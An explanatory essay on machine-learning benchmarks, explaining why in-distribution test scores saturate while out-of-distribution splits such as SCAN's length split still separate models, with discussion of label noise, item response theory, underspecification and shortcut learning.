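# Why scale can conceal failures: benchmarks that saturate on in-distribution data while out-of-distribution splits still separate models

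## Held-out tests, out-of-distribution splits and what a plateau means

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and researchers test it on other examples that they held out of its training. These held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, and on such tests the scores of successive models tend to bunch together just below the maximum. The same models can still score very differently on an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data. Anyone judging progress by scores therefore needs to know which kind of test produced them.

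The examples a model learns from are its training data. Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs match the answers in those data. Model size is the number of parameters. Architecture is the network's structure apart from its size, such as how it encodes the position of a word in a sentence or whether its layers share weights.

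A network with enough parameters can store the answers to its training examples, so a perfect score on those proves little. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, a set of examples that serves only to measure the trained model. A benchmark is a standard test of this kind, usually with a public ranking. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the rest. In a random split, the simplest kind, the researcher shuffles the data, trains on perhaps four fifths and reserves the remainder. Both parts then come from one distribution, meaning a source of examples together with how often it yields each kind. The reserved part is called an in-distribution split, or IID split, for "independent and identically distributed". An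 out-of-distribution split is a test whose examples differ from the training data in a systematic, stated way, such as greater length or new combinations of familiar parts.

What a score on an in-distribution split licenses is fairly precise. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as the model's average error over $n$ test examples,

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

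where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. This number estimates the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average penalty over an endless supply of fresh examples from the same distribution. The estimate is sound if the test examples had no influence on the model, if they are independent draws from that one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Nothing in these conditions concerns examples from anywhere else. To get from a score on one collection of photographs to a claim about image recognition in general, somebody has to argue for extra assumptions.

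Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every correlation in the training data reappears, with the same characteristics, in a test set from the same distribution. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do nearly all the cows in the test photographs, and a network that detects grass will score about as well as one that detects cows.

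A scaling curve plots performance against model size, amount of data or compute (the arithmetic spent on training). The error often follows a power law, $L(N)=aN^{-b}$ for a model of size $N$. *Spectral Reach* (2026) reports this shape for the test error of small language models and of networks that predict the next pixel of an image. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-b}$, but on linear axes the curve appears to level off, which is a good reason to check the axes before calling it a plateau.

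### One set of commands, two splits

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small artificial task called SCAN that makes in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests easy to compare. The model receives a command in a small subset of English and must output the matching sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump, and "jump around left" becomes a left turn and a jump, repeated four times. With 13 words and 6 actions, the grammar yields 20,910 commands, each with a single correct answer.

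For the random split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on 80 percent of the commands and tested them on the other 20 percent. One test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". This command was not in the training data, but each half appeared there 83 times in other commands, so the network only had to combine familiar parts. Their best network got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. A network trained on only 4 percent of the commands still got about 93 percent right.

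The length split divides the same commands by the number of actions in the answer. The training set contains all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contains the remaining 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. A typical test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions, 16 for the first half and 9 for the second. A person who can carry out each half and knows what "and" means can carry out the whole command. The best network got 20.8 percent of the test commands right. Lack of data cannot explain the drop, since the training set was slightly larger than in the random split.

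The cutoff also removes every command of the form "walk around left thrice" from training, because that phrase alone takes 24 actions. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues calculated in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) that about 80 percent of the length test contains this missing template. A network can therefore fail either because the answer is long or because it never saw "around" together with "thrice", and the single score does not distinguish the two.

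*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) also improved on the 20.8 percent, getting 99.7 percent on the length split from a version of GPT-3 by having it break each command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The same model scored 16.2 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, where the worked examples spell out their reasoning but the model does not first break up the command. This experiment differed from the original one, because nobody trained the model on the short commands, and the worked examples include "look around right thrice", an instance of the template that the length split withholds. Still, a model's score on an out-of-distribution split evidently depends a great deal on how people use the model.

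### Curves that meet and curves that stay apart

Two hypothetical charts plot accuracy against model size, with one line for each architecture. The left chart shows the in-distribution split. Its lines start at different heights, rise, and converge just below 100 percent, where they are hard to tell apart. The right chart shows the same trained models on the out-of-distribution split. One line rises steadily, another rises slowly, and a third stays near the bottom.

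*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and found that large differences in out-of-distribution accuracy were typically invisible on the in-distribution split. The same can happen when models differ in size. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested eight language models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The models' errors differed by up to 0.028 units on new participants in familiar experiments and by up to 0.244 on unfamiliar experiments.

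### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark that has plateaued may be either saturated or stagnant. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

SCAN's random split meets both conditions. The best network on that split scored 99.8 percent, and the network with the best record across all of Lake and Baroni's experiments scored 99.7. The standard error of an accuracy $s$ on $n$ items is roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. With about 4,180 test commands, the standard error of the difference between those two scores is 0.11 percentage points, so the 0.1-point gap is noise. On the length split, the best network scored 20.8 percent and the network with the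 best overall record scored 13.8. That gap is eight times its standard error of about 0.85 points, so sampling error cannot explain it, though variation between training runs is a further source of noise. The length split was therefore neither saturated nor stagnant. It would have been stagnant if the leading networks had all scored within a point of 20 percent.

Telling saturation from stagnation requires knowing a benchmark's ceiling, the highest score possible in practice given wrong labels, ambiguous items and unpredictable answers. SCAN's ceiling is 100 percent by construction. For most benchmarks the ceiling is unknown, and Akhtar and colleagues used the best score so far as a stand-in in their survey of 60 benchmarks. This is practical, but some model has always reached the best score so far, so a benchmark where models are stuck at 40 percent can look much like one where they have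 reached the true ceiling at 99 percent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating a tight cluster of low scores as evidence that a task is solved.

Stagnation can end, as it did on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. According to Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides on the study, models clustered below the ceiling until a change of approach spread their scores out. This can't happen on a saturated test, because a better model has no room to score higher.

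### Harder, out-of-distribution, or both

A saturated benchmark can be replaced with one whose items are harder, come from a different source, or both. The two properties are independent, so a harder test may still draw on the same source. A test set made by a plain random split has neither property.

A test that is only harder needs some measure of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took six benchmarks and the answers that thousands of language models had given to them, and fitted a formula from educational testing. In it, a model of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

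$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by $\beta$. The items in the top bin are hard, but they come from the same collection as the rest, so the training data for a model trained on the whole range includes similar items. $\beta$ also does not reliably track what people find difficult. Its correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

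Some out-of-distribution tests in materials science are not hard. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set more than 700 tasks in which a model had to predict properties of a group of materials absent from its training data, such as every compound containing a given element. In 85 percent of the leave-one-element-out tasks on one database, their strongest network predicted formation energies with an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 percent. Most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. There were few real failures, notably on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Calling a test "out-of-distribution" therefore doesn't guarantee that it will separate models.

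SCAN's length split is both difficult and out-of-distribution, and a difference in difficulty can itself be a distribution shift. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on a single difficulty bin and tested them on the others, the benefit of training shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and the models sometimes scored lower than before training. Whether a hard test is out-of-distribution therefore depends on whether the model's training included hard items. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) treats difficulty and distribution shift separately for language models tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When questions were grouped by their distance in meaning from the training data, the tuned models improved on the nearest group and got worse on the farthest.

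All of this assumes that someone knows what the training data were. Outsiders generally don't know this for models trained on much of the internet, and Sculley and colleagues doubt that the idea of a matching distribution still means much for such models. They would instead require that no test item be too similar to anything the model has been exposed to. For models that handle images and text, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, use scoring models to flag objects that fit poorly with the main subject of a picture or appear in an unusual form, and people then check the results. This is workable, but it makes the definition of out-of-distribution depend partly on the scoring models.

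### Two conclusions people draw from a plateau

A high held-out score does not always show mastery. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, stood between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 and passed 90 in less than a year. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe how, after such successes, many studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed on longer sequences, new combinations or text from another domain. On MNIST, though, a test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87 percent and researchers regard it as essentially solved, which is fair if the task is to read small grey digits like those in MNIST. Akhtar and colleagues likewise accept that convergence near the ceiling can reflect real mastery when the benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined capability, but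 the score alone cannot establish that the benchmark meets those conditions.

A flat curve on an in-distribution test doesn't show that scale has stopped helping. On SCAN's random split, the best network was within 0.2 points of the maximum score, so the curve had to go flat whether or not extra size would have helped with longer commands. Oh and Gobet found that size still helped on the test with unfamiliar experiments. An in-distribution curve can also make scale look more helpful than it is under distribution shift. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), a study of networks that learn from tables of data, larger networks gained more and more on the in-distribution test as the training set grew, but only a little under distribution shift.

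## Why a held-out score stops moving

Scores on an in-distribution split can level off for several reasons, only some of which concern what the models have learned. These reasons usually act together, but researchers can often estimate how much each contributes. Their estimates have overturned first impressions in both directions.

### The floor in a scaling law

The power law $L(N)=aN^{-b}$ falls towards zero as models grow. Measured curves tend to fall towards some positive value instead, so researchers add a constant:

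$$\text{error}(N)=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant $E$ is the floor, the error that remains at any model size. The second term is the excess error, which a larger model reduces.

Two invented architectures share an error floor of 2 percent. With $N$ in millions of parameters, the first has an error of $0.02+0.2\,N^{-0.5}$ and the second $0.02+0.4\,N^{-0.5}$. The last column gives the number of test items needed for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, assuming the two scores are independent.

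| Parameters | First architecture | Second architecture | Gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22% | 42% | 20 points | about 40 |
| 100 million | 4% | 6% | 2 points | about 900 |
| 10,000 million | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2 points | about 43,000 |

In every row, the second architecture has twice the excess error of the first and needs four times as many parameters to match it. A fourfold saving in size is very valuable to anyone paying for the training, but on a test of ordinary length the difference in error is too small to distinguish from noise.

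Subtracting the floor would make the difference visible again, since the two excess errors form parallel lines on logarithmic axes. But $E$ is itself an estimate, and near the floor a small mistake in it distorts the comparison. With an estimate of 2.1 percent instead of 2, the largest models in the table would appear to have excess errors of 0.1 and 0.3 percent, a ratio of three instead of two.

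The best-known law of this kind is the Chinchilla law. It describes pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text, as a function of both model size $N$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) identifies the floor as the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the output $Y$ that remains once the input $X$ is known. No model can get below this floor, because the missing information is not in the input. If the information exists elsewhere, supplying it lowers the floor, as when a model receives the document that a factual question is about. But some of the missing information doesn't exist anywhere, since no document determines what the next line of a new poem should be.

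The data term gives a second way for a curve to flatten. If a developer enlarges the model and keeps the training data fixed, $B/D^{\beta}$ stays where it is, and the error levels off above $E$. A plot of error against size alone looks the same in both cases. In Majumdar's own version of the law, only the scarcer of the two resources limits the loss, so extra parameters would buy nothing at all once data ran short. That version rests on assumptions about the statistical structure of the training tasks, but the practical point holds for the Chinchilla law too. A flat size curve is a reason to try more data before concluding that the task has nothing left to teach. (All of these laws concern loss. Accuracy on a benchmark need not follow the same formula.)

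### Wrong labels and unpredictable answers

Mistakes in the test account for part of a benchmark's error floor. The best-studied case is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to virology. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and frontier models have all scored between 88 and 93 since 2024. Developers have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

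Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.49 percent of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some questions have a wrong answer in the key, some have two right answers or none, and some refer to a missing equation or passage. The fault rate varies widely by subject, and in virology it was 57 percent of the questions checked.

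If a share $\rho$ of the items is faulty, and a fully competent model still happens to match the key on a share $g$ of those, the ceiling is

$$1-\rho(1-g).$$

For MMLU this gives 93.5 percent if $g$ is zero, and 95.1 percent if the model matches a faulty key as often as it would by guessing blindly among four options. Lee's estimate of the practical maximum, about 93 percent, is close to the lower value. So a model at 88 percent was still making genuine mistakes on at least 5.5 percent of the questions, and not all the models clustered between 88 and 93 percent had reached the ceiling. Scores above the ceiling would be suspicious. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, which may mean that they had memorised the key.

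Gema and colleagues also report that removing faulty questions changes the rankings. One version of Llama 3.1 went from 16th place in virology to joint first. It had originally scored 57 percent against the leaders' 60 on about 100 questions, a difference of about three answers, so much of the reshuffling could be luck.

Developers often attribute the last few percent of errors on an old benchmark to label noise and move on. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave a range of models sample questions from fifteen benchmarks regarded as saturated, then inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the resulting tests platinum benchmarks because a score of 100 percent is attainable.

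GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems on which leading models then scored about 95 percent. Removing 26 bad questions from a sample of 300 reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so bad questions had caused about half of them. They had caused 77 percent of the errors on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. But they had caused only 5 percent on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions and 10 percent on the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, so nearly all of the errors there were the models' own. The habit of blaming bad questions for the last few percent of errors was therefore about half right for GSM8K and badly wrong for other benchmarks that looked just as saturated.

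Cleaning also restored some of the separation between models. On the 274 remaining GSM8K questions, the models made between 1 and 19 errors, although the strongest models' error counts still differed by only a question or two. The counts of faulty questions are lower bounds, because nobody inspected the questions where every model agreed with the answer key.

Some labels are neither right nor wrong, because people disagree about the answer. *GoEmotions* is a collection of online comments that people labelled with emotions, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates how much of a model's error on it comes from that disagreement. The best of five models had an error of 38.2 percent. A conservative method puts the lowest achievable error at about 15 percent, which would make 39 percent of the model's error irreducible. A less conservative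 method puts it at about 38.5 percent, which would make all of the model's error irreducible. Whether the model has much room to improve therefore depends on how one estimates the noise in a handful of human labels per comment.

Majumdar looked for such ceilings by comparing types of task. Among benchmarks whose top models have similar scores, the top scores were near 100 percent on the mathematics tests but well below that on most writing tests and some ambiguous question-answering tests. We would expect this pattern if writing has a lower ceiling, but also if models had temporarily stopped improving at writing, so the comparison can't establish which explanation is right.

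Faulty items can also make a test look much further from saturated than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed the apparent failures of leading models on six physics benchmarks. On three sets drawn from public sources, they attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model. One automatic grader had given no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the answer key had the equivalent expression $\sqrt6P/18$.

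Correcting the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. But the corrected set has 116 questions where the original had 202, and the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. If the model scored zero on all 86 missing questions, dropping them would alone have raised its score to about 82 percent. Dropping them is legitimate if all of them were defective, but nobody looked for defective questions among those the model had passed.

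Better evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of those. Under the same grader, the score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent after the repairs. On CritPt, a third set written by experts, the published score was 32.3 percent, but the model scored 82.6 percent on the original wording of the 56 problems that the physicists audited. Most of that difference must come from the grading or the reference answers.

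Hard benchmarks are especially prone to this because few people can check the answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the first version of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the total.

### Sampling error and the rare item

Suppose a test has 1,000 sound items with no errors in the key. Model A answers 98 percent of them correctly. Model B answers 97 percent, because it fails the ten items that need a certain rule, which it never learned because a simpler rule fitted nearly all of its training data. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is

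$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times0.02}{1000}+\frac{0.97\times0.03}{1000}}\approx0.007,$$

so the gap of one percentage point is about 1.4 standard errors. A careful researcher would call the models indistinguishable. On a test made only of items that need the rule, model B would score zero.

A paired comparison, which compares the two models' answers item by item, can give stronger evidence. Suppose both models fail the same 20 items and B fails ten more. They then disagree on ten items, and A is right on all of them. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 500 tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) draws on the experimental design literature to make statistics of this general kind available to people who evaluate language models. Pairing helps less when the models' errors overlap less. If A and B make their other 20 errors on different items, A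 is right on about 30 of the disagreements and B on about 20, and the difference is again 1.4 standard errors.

If only one item in 1,000 needs the rule, the expected gap between the models is a tenth of a percentage point. A random 1,000-item test would contain one such item on average, and more than a third of these tests would contain none. One disagreement is too few to show that the models differ. Even if all their other errors coincide, reaching the usual significance threshold takes at least six disagreements in A's favour, and a random test would need about 6,000 items to supply them. A researcher who suspected that the models differed on this rule could get the same evidence by writing six items that need it.

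While reading the few errors that remained on the platinum benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues noticed a model answering a question of the form "What happened second?" with the event that happened first. They generated many more questions of that form, and three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, got over 85 percent of them wrong. Another model, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to round up division results that were already whole numbers. It did this 20 percent of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Both models had respectable scores despite these faults, which were found only by reading individual mistakes.

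### How much an easy item can tell

Item response theory, the branch of educational testing behind the difficulty formula that Kordi and colleagues used, gives a general account of why high scores carry little information. Its two-parameter version multiplies the $\theta-\beta$ in that formula by a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply an item separates weaker from stronger models. A small change in ability $\theta$ then changes the chance $P$ of a right answer by $aP(1-P)$ per unit. The answer itself, being either right or wrong, has variance $P(1-P)$. The information that the item carries about ability is the square of that slope divided by the variance:

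$$I=\frac{\big(aP(1-P)\big)^2}{P(1-P)}=a^2P(1-P).$$

The information in an item peaks at $a^2/4$, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. At $P=0.98$ it is $0.0196\,a^2$, about a thirteenth of the peak. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) explains that the information in a test is the sum of the information in its items, so a test on which a model scores 98 percent needs roughly thirteen times as many items to measure ability as precisely as one on which it scores 50 percent.

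If $a=1$ and all items are equally difficult, scores of 98 and 97 percent correspond to abilities 0.42 apart. On a test of 1,000 items, the gap between those scores is 1.4 standard errors. On 1,000 items of medium difficulty, the same two abilities would produce scores of about 55 and 45 percent, a gap of 4.7 standard errors.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to six language-model benchmarks. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 models, then gave each new model the most informative items for its current estimated ability. In a simulated training run on one benchmark, the best items shifted from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end. The method also delayed saturation, which they measured by how steadily a model's score rose during real training. With ten items per benchmark,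 the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.76 under their method, compared with 0.48 under an earlier method of choosing items. So some apparent plateaus in training were failures of measurement. They also found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled, which gives benchmark makers an easy way to look for wrong answer keys. The same theory underlies indices that combine many benchmarks into one estimate of capability.

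A benchmark can also become less informative without its scores visibly levelling off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work, on a scale with no maximum. But when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection in early 2026, little was left to set an upper bound on its ability, and Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One of METR's researchers told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

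Item response theory is less useful for detecting model B's failure. In this form it places every model on a single scale of ability, but B matches A on 99 percent of the items and fails completely on the rest, rather than being slightly weaker overall. Harder items from the same source would expose the failure only if they happened to need the rule B is missing.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

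Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common all this is. For each of 60 text benchmarks they took the five best scores on a public leaderboard, divided the distance between the first and the fifth by its standard error, and converted the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

A value of $S$ near 1 means that the differences between the top models' scores are well within the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (48 percent) showed high or very high saturation, with $S$ of at least 0.7.

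To calculate the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items $n$ with $\sqrt n$ so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The modified error gives $R=0.30$ and $S=0.92$, which is very high saturation. The ordinary error would give $R=1.4$ and $S=0.14$, which counts as low saturation, even though a gap of 1.4 standard errors is not statistically significant.

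Some such adjustment is needed. Five equally good models with independent errors would spread over about 1.6 ordinary standard errors by chance, which gives an index of only 0.07. Still, the 48 percent figure depends more on the convention used for the standard error than the ranking of benchmarks does. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary error, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

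The index also doesn't account for how close the top scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, which is regularly updated, gets 0.99 on the index even though its top models score around 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks include both saturated and stagnant ones.

Of the features examined, age and test size were most consistently associated with the index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age remained one of the strongest predictors in a regression that included the other features. Larger tests were less saturated, partly by construction, since $n$ appears in the formula for the standard error.

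Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated in the raw comparison, but they were also older on average. The data are too limited to support the claim, in Akhtar and colleagues' slides, that private test sets do not prevent saturation. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a halving of the saturation rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

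An observational study of this kind can show how widespread score compression is and which features go along with it, but not what would have happened to a given benchmark if its makers had built it differently. Expert-written tests may last longer because experts write better questions, or because people hire experts when they want a very hard test. Benchmarks with known defects were more saturated than those without, but they were also 20 months older on average, so researchers have had more time to find their defects.

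The sample also has a selection problem. Most of the 60 benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports from major developers, and developers tend to drop a benchmark once its scores stop moving. The old benchmarks in the sample may therefore be unusually slow to saturate, in which case the true effect of age is larger than the measured one. Following the same benchmarks over time would reduce this problem. A cleaner test of whether private test data matters would split a new benchmark at random into public and private halves and check whether the leading models' scores converge sooner on the public half.

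## Why models with equal held-out scores differ on new data

Model B in the 1,000-item example scored only one point below model A, although it had never learned a rule that ten of the items needed. A held-out score measures how often a model errs but not on which inputs, so very different models can have the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same in-distribution error. In that case, the in-distribution split can't be used to choose between them.

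The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ for which that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early weeks equally well, including any days from those weeks that a researcher holds out for testing. But under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30 percent for the first pair and 4.5 percent for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting.

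### How far apart the errors can be

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ a second distribution, with $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ the expected errors of a model $f$ on each. The models that an in-distribution test would pass form the set

$$\mathcal F_\varepsilon=\{f : R_P(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Underspecification matters to the extent that $R_Q$ varies within this set. Suppose that the loss $\ell_f(x)$ on each item lies between 0 and 1, and that every item has the same right answer under both distributions. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of item $x$ under $P$ and $Q$, then

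$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell_f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell_f(x)\;\le\;\Big(\sup_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\,R_P(f).$$

The middle step is the identity that *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) uses to reweight training data for a new population. The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls this kind of guarantee folklore.

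If a model has an error of 2 percent and no item is more than ten times as common under $Q$ as in the original test, its error under $Q$ is at most 20 percent. It reaches that limit if all its mistakes fall on items that become ten times as common. Another model with the same 2 percent error would make no mistakes under $Q$ if all its mistakes on the original test fell on items that disappear.

The upper bound on a model's error loosens quickly as the distribution shift grows. One type of item that model B gets wrong makes up 1 percent of the original test, so on a test made only of that type, each item is 100 times as common. Multiplying B's 3 percent error by 100 gives a bound of 300 percent, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100 percent. Model A's bound is 200 percent, even though A gets all of these items right. The bound depends only on the score and the shift, so it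 can't show that A succeeds on these items while B fails. On this test, it is informative only when the in-distribution error is below 1 percent.

If an item never occurs in training, $p(x)=0$ and the ratio of its test probability to its training probability is infinite. This is true of every test item in SCAN's length split, because the test commands all need more than 22 actions and no training command does. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) derives a bound for partly overlapping distributions, but it has to assume the maximum loss outside the overlap. A model that scores 99.9 percent on short commands could therefore get any score on long ones.

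The ratio can also be unbounded when every item is possible under both distributions. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives the example of a quantity $x$ with density $e^{-x}$ in training and $xe^{-x}$ in the new data. The ratio is then $x$, which has no maximum, so the simple bound fails. But a model with 2 percent error on the training distribution can have at most 9.8 percent error on the new data. It reaches that maximum if it fails on the largest 2 percent of training values, those above 3.9. The worst-case error here depends more on how much weight the new distribution puts on rare items than on the highest ratio.

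These figures are all worst cases. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that analyses based on the distance between distributions are often too pessimistic, because new data can lie entirely outside the training range and still follow the same underlying structure. A program that adds numbers by carrying digits works on 40-digit numbers even if nobody has run it on numbers longer than 35 digits. A model's performance outside the training range depends on which member of $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$ the training procedure returned.

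### What picks one model from the set

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. It comes from the architecture and the training method, which for most neural networks is gradient descent. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent arrives at the one with the smallest weights. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, suspects that a similar preference is the main reason why large networks learn shortcuts, meaning rules that work only as long as some coincidence in the training data holds. For example, a network might identify cows by the texture of the grass around them because it is easier to recognise than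 the shape of a cow.

With unlimited data and a large enough network, a model with the lowest possible error would have to identify cows by shape, because shape is always right and grass is only usually right. Arjovsky concludes that if a network still relies on grass, it had too few training examples or too little capacity, or the test pictures are of a kind that training never covered.

In other problems the shortcut is the best in-distribution rule. Arjovsky coloured handwritten digits red or green, labelled each by whether it was below five, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of one training set, 90 percent of another and 10 percent of the test set. An ordinary network scored 87.4 percent on the training sets and 17.1 percent on the test set. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.5 and 73.0 percent. The ordinary network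 led by about 14 points in distribution, so anyone choosing by that score would have taken the network that did worse on the test set.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the task itself rewards the wrong rule. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The distinction can be tested, because models trained in the same way should all fail in the same way if the task rewards the shortcut, but in different ways if the task does not determine which rule a model learns.

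### Shortcuts when a reliable feature is available

A model can use a shortcut, such as an image's background, even when a reliable feature, such as shape, always determines the answer and is not much harder to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) demonstrates this with linear classifiers. In its tasks, a simple linear boundary on the reliable feature is enough to classify every example correctly, while the shortcut takes only two values, is sometimes wrong, and is independent of the reliable feature within each class.

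Their classifier computes

$$h(x)=\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf s+v\,z+c,$$

where $\mathbf s$ is the reliable feature (the animal's shape), $z$ is the shortcut (the background, coded $+1$ or $-1$), $\mathbf u$ and $v$ are the weights on shape and background, $c$ is a constant, and the sign of $h(x)$ gives the answer. Given enough time on data that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights for which $h(x)$ is on the right side of zero by at least 1 for every training example.

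If all cows looked alike and all camels looked alike, there would be only four kinds of picture, and the max-margin classifier would set $v$ to zero however strongly the animals correlated with the background. So correlation alone doesn't explain the failure. But real animals vary. Using handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples requires larger weights, possibly because a larger sample contains more unusual examples.

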